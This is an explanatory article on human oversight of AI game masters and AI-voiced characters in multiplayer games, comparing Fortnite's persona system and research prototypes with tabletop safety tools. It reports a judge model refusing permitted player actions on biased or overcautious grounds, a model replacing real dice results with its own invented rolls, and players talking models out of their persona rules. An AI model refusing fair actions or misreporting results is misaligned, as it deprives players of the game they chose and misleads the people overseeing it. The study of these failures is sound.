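# Real-time human oversight of AI game masters and AI characters in multiplayer games

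## What AI game masters and characters do, and where a person can step in

A game master (GM) runs a role-playing game by narrating the story, ruling on what the players attempt and speaking for the characters they don't control. In Dungeons & Dragons, the GM is called the dungeon master. Video games give part of this work to non-player characters (NPCs), which are characters that no player controls, such as guards, shopkeepers and quest-givers. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, can now do both jobs. An AI character is an NPC whose words such a model generates during play.

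Oversight of these systems means that a person can notice a bad line or ruling and act on it. This is harder than in older games because the line does not exist until a player prompts it. In a multiplayer game, other players may hear it at the same moment.

AI models take over varying amounts of the GM's job. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) distinguish tools that assist a human GM, for example by suggesting dialogue for minor characters, from programs that run the game alone. AI Dungeon, a text adventure whose content filter set off a dispute in 2021, is a program of the second kind. So is the paper's own system, also called CriticaLLM, which invents a plot, leads the players through three rooms of a dungeon and chooses the enemies' moves. A second language model, the judge model, first checks each action a player types against the rules, the story and the state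 of the room. It then either passes the action to the GM model or sends the player a refusal with a reason.

### Written lines and generated lines

Epic Games' Fortnite has both the old and the new kind of character. Outside developers build their own maps, called islands, in Unreal Editor for Fortnite, and can choose how the characters on them talk.

The older method is a dialogue tree. The developer draws a graph in which each box holds one line for the character or one reply for the player, and arrows show which boxes can come next. In the sample from Epic Games' *Creating Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, a character asks the player to hand in an essay. The player can agree and receive five gold, or ask why they should. If the player refuses, the character will not help with a later quest. A colleague could read the whole sample in a minute before release, and no player could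 make the character say a line that nobody wrote.

Epic's newer system, called conversations, replaces the tree with a persona prompt, which the developer writes to tell the model who the character is, what it knows and how it behaves. Epic released the system as an experiment in April 2026 and opened it to published islands on 30 July, as announced in Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). The worked example in Epic Games' *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* is a fortune teller named Gizellda, who greets clients in riddles, blames the stars when a future is unclear and recites a haiku if anyone mentions the desert. Although the developer has approved that description, nobody has approved her individual replies, such as what she will tell a player who asks about a dead grandmother.

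Studios cannot close this gap simply by testing more. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 papers, points out that small changes in context can alter a model's output even with its randomness set to zero. Ordinary quality assurance relies on the same input giving the same result. In one reviewed project, the developers found that short personality prompts "can't cover all scenarios" and that the model produced unintended violence in situations the prompts didn't cover.

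Another project in the same review offers a compromise. It had the model write several versions of each line before release, in different emotional tones, and a simple algorithm chose among them during play. People can read everything in advance, as with a dialogue tree, but players give up the open conversation that was the reason for using a language model.

### One exchange at the castle gate

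Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) illustrates the system with a player who wants to enter a tournament. The player must reach a certain level and then persuade an AI character that they are worthy. If they do both, the game opens the castle gates to let them in.

According to Epic Games' *ai session*, a reference page for programmers, each request to the model includes the character's personality, a set of pinned facts and the conversation history, which the system shortens automatically as it grows. The island's code can also change the prompt during play, for example to tell the gatekeeper that the player has just won a match.

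The player presses a key and speaks. The audio goes to a language model, which writes a reply as text. Epic Games named Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the model in its April post, but its current documentation describes models that Epic hosts itself and a synthetic voice from ElevenLabs V4 Turbo that speaks the reply.

Alongside its spoken reply, the model can fill in a small form, called structured output. Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that the developer defines the form's fields and describes in plain words what belongs in each. A field can hold a number, a true-or-false value, a choice from a list or a piece of text. The developer also describes when the model should send the form and names the function that the game will run on receiving it. The gatekeeper would need only one true-or-false field, for whether the player has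 been convincing. Ordinary code can check the level requirement without the model. If the model wrongly enters "true", the game lets in a player who has not earned it, and a filter for offensive language would not catch the error.

Epic has also added safety layers on top of the model to keep replies within its rules. According to Epic Games' *NPC Persona component*, the system signals that the character has begun to speak before moderation finishes, and at that point the island's code can cancel the speech. A later signal carries the final message, which is either the original line or a canned replacement. Players may therefore hear the start of a sentence that the safety layer later rejects. The same reply also produces separate structured output, and Epic describes the actions attached to it as "fire-and-forget". A careful developer might delay an action, such as opening a gate, until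 the final message arrives.

A player talking to an AI character probably shares the conversation with other players. The sample code in Epic Games' *Add an NPC to a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* puts every player in the play space into one voice channel with the character. When several AI characters share a channel, the system copies the conversation history to each of them.

### Before, during and after the line

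People do most of their work on this exchange before it happens. Epic sets rules for developers, parents decide whether a child's account may talk to AI characters, and the developer writes and tests the persona prompt. Epic Games' *Using the Prompt Editor Tool in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a testing tool that can produce replies in bulk and show which prompt and earlier messages led to a given answer. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* lists seventeen of Epic's own characters whose personas developers can no longer edit, including Peely, a walking banana.

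Researchers also rely heavily on this stage. In 37 of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, the persona prompt carried the restrictions on the character. Only two projects implemented guardrails, meaning automated checks or limits outside that prompt. A persona prompt takes little effort to write, but a determined player can often persuade the model to ignore it.

Testing can also miss what the live system will do. Wert, in *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player*, a bug report on Epic's developer forum, described a character that kept addressing the player as "unknown user". This was only odd in the testing tool, but in the game it triggered the safety layer, which replaced the line with a stock refusal to talk about "these things". The developer could not have predicted this false positive, in which a check blocks acceptable text, from the testing tool. The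 person who replied on the forum reported similar results and promised work on the rules behind them.

During the exchange a person can approve a line before anyone hears it, veto it, pause the scene or take over the character's voice. A human GM who reads a model's suggestions before speaking them has all of these powers. In Fortnite, the island's code has some rough equivalents. It can cancel speech as it starts, detach one player from the conversation, rewrite the character's personality or clear the history. A developer could connect these functions to a button for a human host, who would have very little time to press it.

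After the exchange, people can report it, review it and repair any damage. A Fortnite player can report an AI character from the game's menu, and Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* explains that the report goes to Epic's teams for review, along with a text log of the conversation. Epic otherwise stores neither the player's audio nor a transcript, which is good for privacy but leaves staff with no record of a bad exchange that nobody reported.

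Strictly, oversight is real-time only when a person's decision can change an exchange while it is still going on. Approving, vetoing, pausing and taking over all count. Writing a good prompt or reading a report the next morning does not, though a report that reaches a moderator during the session could. An automated filter acts quickly enough, but it applies decisions that someone made earlier, so it is part of real-time human oversight only when a person watches what it does and can overrule it.

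Speed limits how much of this is practical. In the papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, the cloud-hosted models GPT-4 and GPT-4o took between 2.6 and 15 seconds to reply, while games usually aim for under one second. In the study with the 15-second wait, 40 per cent of participants complained about delay. Newer models may well answer faster, but a human approver's reading time adds to the wait. Players around a table or in a turn-based text game can tolerate that, but it is hard to imagine it working in a spoken conversation in the middle of a match.

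The other obstacle is the volume of replies. To illustrate costs, Mian and colleagues imagine a game with a million daily players who each have fifty exchanges with AI characters, which makes fifty million replies a day. At five seconds a reply, reading them all would take about 69,000 hours, or some 8,700 eight-hour shifts, every day. People can review only a small fraction of a large game's conversations, so the game needs a way to select them.

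### The failures to catch

Harmful content is the failure most people think of first. In 2025, for example, an AI Darth Vader in Fortnite swore at players, as TechSpot recalled in its coverage of Epic's plans for more such characters. Harmful content is also the easiest failure to recognise, since a person or a filter can often judge a line of dialogue without knowing anything about the game.

Unfair rulings are harder to spot. In tests of CriticaLLM, Berlaimont and colleagues saw the judge model let a male character leave the group to explore but stop a female character from doing so, on the ground that a girl should not go through the dungeon alone. The refusal contained no forbidden word, and someone who saw only that ruling might have taken it for caution. The same model refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical, which is defensible reasoning but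 a poor ruling for a fantasy game. All nine of the experienced players who tried the system had an action refused at some point, and three leaned towards calling the refusals illegitimate. Rulings can also be too lenient. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as the GM in a horror game and found that roughly one required dice roll in ten never happened. A plausible but irrelevant argument from the player was the most effective way to avoid a roll.

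A character can also give away the plot. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models keep to what their character could have heard or understood. Each of the 480 scenes had a twin in which only the hidden fact differed, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Characters played by 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, used speech they could not understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and speech they could not hear at a rate 72 points above. Most of the models used the secret even though they could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, but changing the scene layout and character description together brought the problem back in two of them. Giving the model only what the character observes stopped the leak. In Fortnite, for example, the traitor's name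 should stay out of the gatekeeper's prompt until the gatekeeper has learned it.

Harmful advice and attachment become risks when players treat a character as a confidant or partner. A player may tell a quest-giver about thoughts of self-harm, and an improvised in-character answer could do damage. Epic's AI characters are supposed to direct such a player to professional help. Attachment builds more slowly. A lonely player can come to depend on a character as a partner without any single line being objectionable, so a check that reads one line at a time will probably miss it. Epic's developer rules forbid romantic companions.

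One player can also spoil a character for everyone else. Mian and colleagues note that all the designs they reviewed assume a single player, and warn that in a shared game a hostile player could alter a character for everyone who meets it later in the session. Suppose someone spends ten minutes persuading the castle gatekeeper that the next group to arrive are thieves. The accusation is now in the gatekeeper's history, so he may be hostile to the group when they arrive, even though the first player may have broken no rule. The island's code can clear the history, but that also erases whatever honest players had achieved with the gatekeeper. Otherwise the accusation can remain until the round ends, when Fortnite clears the session.

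## How human game masters set limits and stop play

Human GMs also improvise, so nobody can approve their lines in advance. Tabletop groups instead use safety tools, which are agreed procedures for setting limits on content or stopping a scene. Most games now at least mention one, according to Rascal's *The X-Card was created because Dave didn’t like the vibe*.

The tools also correct an imbalance in which the GM usually has the last word, even on complaints about the GM. *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020) quotes John Stavropoulos, a New York organiser of convention games, on how GMs used to handle players' concerns. A player could voice a concern, but the GM decided how seriously to take it and sometimes ignored it.

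### Agreeing limits before the first game

Many groups meet before play begins for a "session zero". D&D Beyond's *How to Run a Session 0 for Your D&D Game* compares this to adjusting the screen brightness before starting a video game. The players often create their characters together and discuss what kind of game they want. The sample questions in D&D Beyond's *Running a Session Zero for Dragonlance* include how much combat people would like and whether they accept that their characters might die.

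Groups also talk about content that someone may not want at all. Edwards (2003), in *Sex and Sorcery*, a supplement to his game Sorcerer, supplied terms that many groups still use. A line marks something that may not happen in the game, while a veil covers something that may happen but that nobody describes. In his example of a veil, a player's character takes a demon into an alley for sex, and the narration resumes when they walk out.

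Edwards reasoned that a committee can rate a film for other people, but role-players are their own audience and have to set their own standards. Under his rule, "the most sensitive person" in the group sets the lines. He said he had no procedure for finding out where that person's line was, and could only suggest playing a short, low-risk game to find out.

The current Dungeons & Dragons rules, which appear in D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, define a hard limit as a topic that nobody may mention or describe, and a soft limit as one that the group handles carefully and drops quickly if necessary. The copy of the rules on Roll20, a site for playing tabletop games online, also explains a form for collecting players' limits. The game master (GM) writes down the game's theme and anything in it likely to cause trouble. Each player then marks hard limits with an X and soft ones with a question mark,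 and adds any that the GM missed. Players can leave their names off. The GM merges the answers into one list for the whole group, and nobody may bargain over the limits on it.

The GM raises the list again when a new player joins or the story changes tone, and anyone can add to it privately or in the middle of a scene. According to the rules, though, some things, such as characters getting hurt, are hard to exclude from a game about fighting monsters.

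Pathfinder, another fantasy game, gives groups a default list of limits, which Archives of Nethys' *Running the Game* reproduces. For instance, player characters never commit torture or harm children, and sex always happens off-screen. Players can change these defaults, and if one of them wants a subject banned, the GM bans it without asking why. The list helps people who have never had to think about their limits, and it gives strangers a starting point.

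Even a careful list of limits can fail. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, Stavropoulos describes a comedy game in which a player asked for no non-consensual sex, then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that she didn't want it to happen to her character.

Other limits are impossible to write down because the player doesn't know about them yet, or because the trigger looks harmless. Certain kinds of snowstorm set off Stavropoulos's trauma from a car accident, but cars and accidents don't. A GM could avoid every topic on a standard list of sensitive subjects and still set it off by describing such a storm.

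### Stopping a scene

Stavropoulos's own answer was the X-card, an index card with an X drawn on it that lies in the middle of the table. Before play, the GM explains the card and asks whether everyone agrees to use it or would prefer another tool. Anyone, including the GM, can lift or tap the card at any time without having to give a reason. The group then removes whatever prompted this from the story and continues playing. Anyone who needs more than that can call a break and talk in private. Roll20's *An Introduction to Lines and Veils* describes how online groups have adapted the card by typing an X in the chat.

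Stavropoulos has seen players use the X-Card hundreds of times, often for small things. One player was trying to give up smoking and didn't want to hear about an NPC with a cigarette. Another use came after someone introduced funny elves into a realistic horror game. In a more serious case, he acted out turbulence on a plane and a player felt an old trauma coming back. Removing the turbulence was not enough, so the group stopped the game to help.

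He encourages trivial uses, and often taps the card on himself early in a game after describing something too gory. Players who have seen the card used casually are more likely to use it when they badly need it. Casual use also protects players' privacy, because if people tap for silly elves as well as for traumatic memories, a tap alone doesn't reveal the reason.

*Script Change* (Sheldon, 2013) divides the single signal into several, named after the controls of a video player. Pause stops everything. Rewind takes the group back to an earlier point to play the scene differently. Fast-Forward skips the rest of a scene, which still happened in the story, so it works like a veil that a player can add during play. Frame-by-Frame means the group goes slowly and checks in along the way, and Resume restarts play. Any player or GM can call any of these, including on someone else's behalf, by speaking,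 tapping a card or typing a symbol.

Sheldon asks for a little more explanation than Stavropoulos does. The person who calls a halt should identify what caused the trouble, so that it doesn't come up again, but can keep the reason private. That person also decides what a rewind means for the story. The events may never have happened, or they may become a character's dream.

Sheldon designed Pause partly as a rejection of the X-card, which had set off a traumatic reaction. The game designer Meguey Baker similarly told White that, for someone who grew up with abuse at home, a card that makes everybody act as though nothing happened can feel like the rule of silence they grew up with. Sheldon therefore insists that a rewind changes only the fiction, and that the group should still acknowledge what the players went through. Stavropoulos now gives a similar warning about his own card, which is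 one reason he asks for consent before using it.

### One tap at the table

Suppose four players' characters are riding a lift into an abandoned mine. The game master describes the cable snapping, the cage jamming between two levels and the lamp going out. One player has just rolled well to grab the broken cable when another taps the X-card.

The GM stops mid-sentence and thanks her. The GM doesn't ask why she tapped, but does need to know what to take out, which could be the fall, the darkness or the cramped cage, so the GM asks only, "What should I change?" She says she would rather not be shut in. If she had gone quiet instead, the GM would have called a break and spoken to her alone.

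The group rewinds to the top of the shaft, where the characters now find a staircase. This is slightly unfair to the player who grabbed the cable, who loses a good roll. Groups that use Script Change for dice as well as content rewind to before the action, and the player must then try something reasonably different. This group might agree to let him keep the success for a later climb. Somebody says "resume", and the characters start down the stairs.

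After the tap, the GM quietly replaces a cave-in planned for the next level with a collapsing bridge. The GM adds "being shut in" to the group's list without the player's name, and asks her after the game whether she is all right. The tap takes a second and the repair perhaps a minute. The repair is that quick because everyone has stopped playing and one person, the GM, knows both the story so far and what is coming.

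### The GM's own judgement

A card only works if someone touches it. Baker told White that the original safety tool was noticing that a friend at the table looked uncomfortable and being willing to stop the story for them. Under Pathfinder's rules, GMs should likewise watch players' body language and, if someone seems unhappy, pause, steer the story elsewhere or talk with them privately. They should also never make the uncomfortable person responsible for solving the problem, which is a fair criticism of relying on the card alone.

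Fairness also depends on judgement, because players constantly try things that no rule covers. Archives of Nethys' *Special Considerations* advises the GM to make a quick ruling, explain it by comparison with earlier ones and keep the game moving. If a player had to pass an athletics check last month to attack while swinging from a chandelier, a player attacking while hanging from a rope bridge should need the same check. When in doubt, the GM rules in the player's favour and reconsiders the ruling afterwards. If it was a mistake, the GM tells everyone before the next session.

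GMs can also allow something once without making it a rule. In Pathfinder's example, a player wants to grab a giant spider and aim its web at another enemy. The GM likes the idea but expects the group to carry a spider around for the rest of the campaign if it becomes a rule. The GM therefore says yes and warns them that it will only work this time. This is much more permissive than the approach of CriticaLLM's judge model, which did not let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost. A human GM following Pathfinder's advice would probably have let the player roll.

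GMs differ on whether players can take back an action they realize was a mistake. A common compromise in the Roll20 copy of the D&D rules lets players change their minds until they learn the consequences. The same rules allow a GM who rolls dice behind a screen to ignore an occasional deadly hit to save a character, as long as the players never find out. This gives GMs some power that players can't check, and players accept it because they trust the GM.

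If one player is spoiling the game, the GM usually deals with it in private. Archives of Nethys recommends a conversation away from the table, or during a break if it can't wait. A player who keeps being cruel to others or wrecking the plot may have to leave, but the GM should first check with the rest of the group that this is the right decision. D&D Beyond warns GMs not to accept the excuse "that's what my character would do".

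### Objections, and how much anyone knows

Some GMs object that safety tools interrupt the game and limit what they can create. White quotes a Reddit thread in which one GM told players, "I'm not here to coddle you." Another poster, who gets anxious in crowds, said the campaign could still include them, but wanted to be spared a detailed description of bodies pressing in from every side. Stavropoulos also argues that the card frees GMs to take more risks, because they no longer have to guess what everyone can bear. He admits that this can go too far, with people playing more intensely than they otherwise would, but says he has rarely seen it.

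One forum poster whom White quotes complained that people are bad at saying before play where their lines are. As a result, the group stays well away from anything near a line and loses a good deal of material that nobody would have minded. This seems right to me about long lists, and it is a reason to prefer short ones backed by a signal that people can use during play.

Others worry about misuse. In 2013 the game designer Vincent Baker argued that a well-made game already contains the protection it needs, and that the X-card might subtly provoke people and make play less safe. Stavropoulos replied that all the bad examples offered were theoretical, while many good ones came from real games. Baker has since reversed his view on whether separate safety tools belong in well-designed games, telling White that they can offer protection that a game's own rules can't.

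Stavropoulos's examples would leave out players who had a bad time and left without saying anything, which weakens his reply. The X-card also can't protect players from a GM who refuses to honour it, and White describes hostility from people running games. At one convention, a GM tore up an X-card and slammed it down in front of an organiser during an argument about who could join his table.

The hardest problem is that a distressed person may not use a safety tool. The game designer Ash Kreider was unhappy with the violent end of a campaign in 2006. When another player asked why Kreider hadn't set a hard line, Kreider answered that it would have felt like cheating. Kreider later became a strong advocate of safety tools.

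There are several partial remedies. Stavropoulos moves the X-Card closer to less confident players, and says that a GM must never answer a later complaint with "but you didn't use the X-Card". D&D Beyond suggests that a player can have a friend give the signal for them. In Sheldon's silent check, one player shows two thumbs up to another. The other player answers on a scale from two thumbs up for "having fun" to two thumbs down for "not okay". The Renegades gaming club at Mount Holyoke College requires check-ins after every session, an anonymous limits form and a way to interrupt play, according to its *Safety Systems*.

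Klein and Voorhees (2024), in *It's All Fun and Games 'Til Somebody Loses an I*, examine a case in which harm still occurred. An in-game sexual assault led to the cancellation of Far Verona, a streamed role-playing game. Klein and Voorhees studied the players' and GM's accounts, and argue that groups cannot rely on the X-card or lines and veils to prevent emotional harm. One case is not enough to estimate how often these tools fail.

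The evidence in favour is no more systematic. White analysed forum arguments, corresponded with several of the people involved, and concluded that the most convincing evidence seemed to be testimony from actual play. The download page for Sheldon's *Script Change RPG Toolbox* shows 118 ratings averaging five stars, but they come from people who were looking for a safety tool. A useful test would assign some groups a tool and others none, then ask every player afterwards about moments when they wanted to stop and didn't. It is reasonable to believe that the tools help many people, but without such a test nobody can quantify the benefit.

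### What software can copy

A game could easily store players' limits by showing each player the D&D form and merging the answers. It could then give the list to the model or check every line against it. This suits hard limits on concrete things, such as spiders. Soft limits are harder to handle because they require care, and software can't easily test whether a description was careful enough. A form also wouldn't have revealed the misunderstanding in Stavropoulos's comedy game, where somebody had to ask the player what she meant.

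A stop button is also simple, and it could improve on the X-card by letting a player press it without the others seeing who did. In Fortnite, a developer could give every player a button that cancels a character's speech. But the X-card's no-questions rule depends on trust. Someone who taps the card for fun at a table has to face the people whose game they are spoiling, while a bored stranger online could press the button every ten seconds without facing anyone.

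Rewinding takes more work because the game needs a saved copy of its state and the conversation from before the scene. The mine lift has to be removed from the history sent to the model as well as from the players' screens, or the model may bring it up again. In a live game, other players may have kept playing, and going back would erase what they had done since. Limits are also harder to reconcile when many strangers share one character, because following those of the most sensitive person among hundreds might leave very little to talk about.

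Rewinding seems to have become popular first among AI game masters. AI Dungeon lets players undo a turn, ask for another version of a reply or edit the text, all without giving a reason. These commands probably appeal to players because they can be used to get a better story as well as to remove something unpleasant. They fall short of a safety tool that the whole group has agreed on, and they help only after the player has read the reply. CriticaLLM's judge model acts before the reply, but it has no list of what the players want to avoid.

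The GM's judgement is much harder to copy. A developer could have software watch players through their webcams for signs of distress, though this would considerably reduce their privacy. Even then, the software would lack what a GM learns from playing with the same group for a year, such as that one player always goes quiet when her brother is winning.

Players also take a GM's request to tone it down seriously because they chose the GM and will all see one another next week. Stavropoulos thinks the speech introducing the X-card is more important than the card, because players learn from it that the people around them matter more than the game. A program could display the same speech, but players would have less reason to believe it.

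## A human game master who approves the model's text

A group can use a language model and still keep a human GM's judgement if the model writes only to the GM, who chooses what to pass on to the players. Zhu, Martin and colleagues (2023) built CALYPSO, an assistant of this kind for Dungeons & Dragons, and followed its use for four months.

### What the GM receives

They first interviewed seven GMs, with one to 39 years of experience, about running fights they hadn't planned. Much of the difficulty was the reading. A published D&D monster entry averages 374 words and can run to 2,307, and a GM may need several monsters at once while the players wait. One GM wanted a draft scene to check and then read aloud, edit or take ideas from. Two others imagined reading the draft aloud word for word. One of them would do this to gain time to read the monster's entry, and so would give players the text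 before learning the facts needed to check it.

Zhu and colleagues then invited 71 players and GMs to a shared game on the chat service Discord, where everyone typed instead of speaking. When a GM rolled a random group of monsters, they could press a button to send the monsters' entries and a description of the place to GPT-3, which wrote a short briefing. A second tool opened a private chat with ChatGPT about the same encounter. The third tool was a general chatbot that players could also use, and it was given no information about the encounter.

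One GM's players found a ship's figurehead washed up on a shore. The GM asked the model in the private chat to describe it, and when the players looked more closely, asked how it was carved and who might have made it. At each step the GM could paste the reply into the game, take a good phrase from it, or write something else. Zhu and colleagues list three GMs who used descriptions verbatim, five who picked out phrases, and four who disagreed with the model and wrote their own. Two of the GMs who used descriptions verbatim also picked out phrases. Zhu and colleagues don't count how many descriptions were used unedited.

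GMs had little time to improve the model's text. Conversations in the private chat averaged 2.3 exchanges, compared with 45 for the general chatbot, which people used at leisure. This was also a typed game, where a minute's pause does little harm. A GM speaking to players across a table can probably pause for only a few seconds.

The first briefings stuck closely to the published entries, and GMs found them dull, rating them helpful in 13 encounters and unhelpful in seven. Zhu and colleagues then told the model to draw on mythology and common sense. GMs rated the new briefings helpful in 55 encounters and unhelpful in two, but gave no verdict on half of the encounters. The new briefings also contained more inventions. Some were welcome, such as the mottled fur of a pack of magical dogs, which the rules don't describe. Others were wrong. The model gave telepathy to giant spiders and wings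 to a frost salamander, and players who believe it has wings may plan a whole fight around them.

We know about those errors because GMs noticed them. A GM who missed an error and read it out would not have reported it, and might even have rated the text "helpful". The model also sometimes made up dice rolls. When a GM typed a command for the separate dice-rolling program into the chat, the model could ignore the real roll and reply with its own result, such as 18 for a yeti trying to hide.

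### Assistants that listen to the table

Typing questions takes a GM's attention away from the players, so other researchers have tried software that follows the game by itself. *Towards Computational Support with Language Models for TTRPG Game Masters* (Kelly, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin, 2023) describes a system that transcribes the talk at the table, picks out players' questions and suggests answers in character. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports that this work became part of a larger tool, *Shoelace* (Acharya, Kelly and colleagues, 2023). Shoelace lays out the planned story as a network of linked scenes so that the GM can find the right material quickly.

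A listening assistant can easily become another thing for the GM to manage. Zhu, Osgood and Callison-Burch (2025), in *First Steps Towards Overhearing LLM Agents*, recorded 41.5 hours of D&D and fed the recordings to five models in ten-second pieces. The models' tasks included suggesting when to show a character's portrait and words on a screen visible to all the players. To judge the suggestions, the GM marked moments during play when help would have been welcome, and the players later rated the suggestions.

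On that task, GPT-4o was right about one time in three when working from audio, and made 199 wrong suggestions. When working from a transcript, it was right less than one time in ten and made 1,154 wrong suggestions, or about 28 an hour for a GM to dismiss while running a game. Transcripts leave out the speakers' voices, which is why one model combined a line from an Admiral Cutter, the GM's aside to the table and a player's question into a single speech by the admiral.

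Listening also reduces privacy, since the microphone records everyone at the table for the whole session. The players in this study had agreed to the recording and were paid. Strangers in an online match would need to know about it too.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones lose track of a story less often. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (Dodd and Brown, 2026) studied three seasons of Adventure AI, a podcast whose GM prepares and runs D&D games with ChatGPT. It noted nine cases of the model missing context in the 2023 season, four in 2024 and one in 2025. Some of the improvement came from the group, who had learned to tell the model which of its ideas they were using. The model still produced overpowered characters and items in 2025, and Dodd and Brown did not see the group use it effectively in real time in any of the three seasons.

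Better models also make it tempting to remove the human approver. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a GM program that runs a text game for one player, and CriticaLLM runs one for a group.

### Taking over the character

A person can also play the character directly. Online games employed people to do this long before language models, although most staff with the title "game master" handled complaints and technical problems. The Matrix Online, which ran from 2005 to 2009, had staff who played characters from the films in live events. People who run characters can also make mistakes. In a 1997 test of Ultima Online, its creator Richard Garriott appeared before a crowd as the king, Lord British, and a player killed him with a fire spell because nobody had made sure the king was invulnerable.

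The closest studies of a person and a language model jointly voicing one character come from theatre. *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators* (Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson, 2021) describes an improvised show in which GPT-3 wrote lines for a narrator. Automated filters removed offensive sentences, and a human operator then selected from the remaining lines, cut or reworded them, and read the result aloud.

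In one 12-minute scene, the model produced 455 sentences. If they averaged six words and the operator read four words a second, reading them all would have taken more than 11 minutes. The operator was also watching the actors, typing summaries for the model and animating the narrator's face. The operator repeatedly typed the heroine's name as Sally instead of Sandra, so an actor stepped in to play a Sally, which turned the mistake into a joke. In a murder mystery, the same mistake might send the players after the wrong suspect.

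For 26 shows at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, the company divided this work. One person typed context for the models, a second chose lines on a tablet, and an actor with an earpiece spoke them. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people choosing lines still did not consistently pick the most appropriate one. They had to listen to the scene while reading a constant stream of text that arrived late. The arrangement also needed two people behind the scenes for one character, which few games could staff outside a special event.

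When a human host hands a character back to the model, the host's words need to be in the conversation history. Suppose a host takes over the castle gatekeeper from Epic's example and promises a player entry at dawn. If the promise isn't in the history, the gatekeeper may later deny having made it. Adventure AI's GM had this trouble in the first season, after choosing among the model's options without telling it which he had picked. Edits, like rewinds, have to be made in the model's history as well as on the players' screens.

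### Whether the final say protects players

A GM who reads all of the model's text before the players see it should catch a slur or a spoiler for the GM's own plot. Errors that sound reasonable are harder to catch. In Adventure AI's first season, the GM used a twist from the model for the final battle, which turned out to be almost unwinnable, and the players complained that they had no say in the ending. He had prepared the adventure in advance, so lack of time was not the main reason he missed the problem.

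He also deferred to the model on a ruling. It had suggested that players could negotiate their way out of mind control, and he allowed this "even though normally I wouldn't". Dodd and Brown observed that when the players worried about a bad riddle, they blamed the chatbot, although the GM had selected the riddle. An approver who escapes blame for the model's text has less incentive to check it.

Psychologists call this kind of deference automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it seen in aviation and the monitoring of automated tasks: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system failed to flag. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

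The best figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced. A GM who has had a month of good briefings is in much the same position as those radiologists after the first ten mammograms.

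Another experiment is even closer to a GM's job, because the participants approved text written for someone else. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 family doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal adequately with the errors, even though they were checking statements in their own field.

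Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This is probably because errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them, and because a doctor checking a note often remembers the conversation. Time also matters. In simulations covered by the same paper, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

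A GM can easily check the model's text against the story, having invented much of it, but may need a minute and a half to look up a monster's abilities. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its answers become harder to verify, so a GM is likely to defer most on those abilities. Showing people the machine's reasons does not reliably help, and can increase their trust in wrong answers.

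Attention also fades. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10 to 15 per cent within the first half hour. A GM may stay attentive for longer, because reading a story is more interesting than watching a pointer. But someone hired to approve shopkeepers' small talk for a whole shift has a task fairly close to Mackworth's.

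None of these experiments involved games, where most errors do far less harm than a missed tumour and a GM can correct a mistake by telling the players that the salamander has no wings. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a human approver catches most plausible mistakes. Researchers could test this in games by copying Biro's design, putting four errors into 18 drafted scenes and counting how many reach the players. The experiment would be cheap, and a studio would learn more from it than from another survey of whether GMs find the drafts helpful.

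### How many conversations one person can approve

An approver who reads 240 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary silent reading, needs ten seconds to read a 40-word reply from an AI character. If it takes another five seconds to recall who the player is, decide and press a button, each reply takes 15 seconds. The number of conversations one person can handle is then the time between replies in a single conversation divided by 15 seconds.

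| Kind of play | Time between replies | Conversations at full stretch | Conversations at half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | 15 seconds | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Quick typed chat | 30 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| Turn-based text game | 2 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| Play by post | 1 hour | 240 | 120 |

The half-load figures are more realistic because replies don't arrive at even intervals. When two replies arrive together, one player has to wait, and an approver working at full load never has the spare time to clear the queue. The full-load figures also leave no time for editing, looking anything up or taking breaks.

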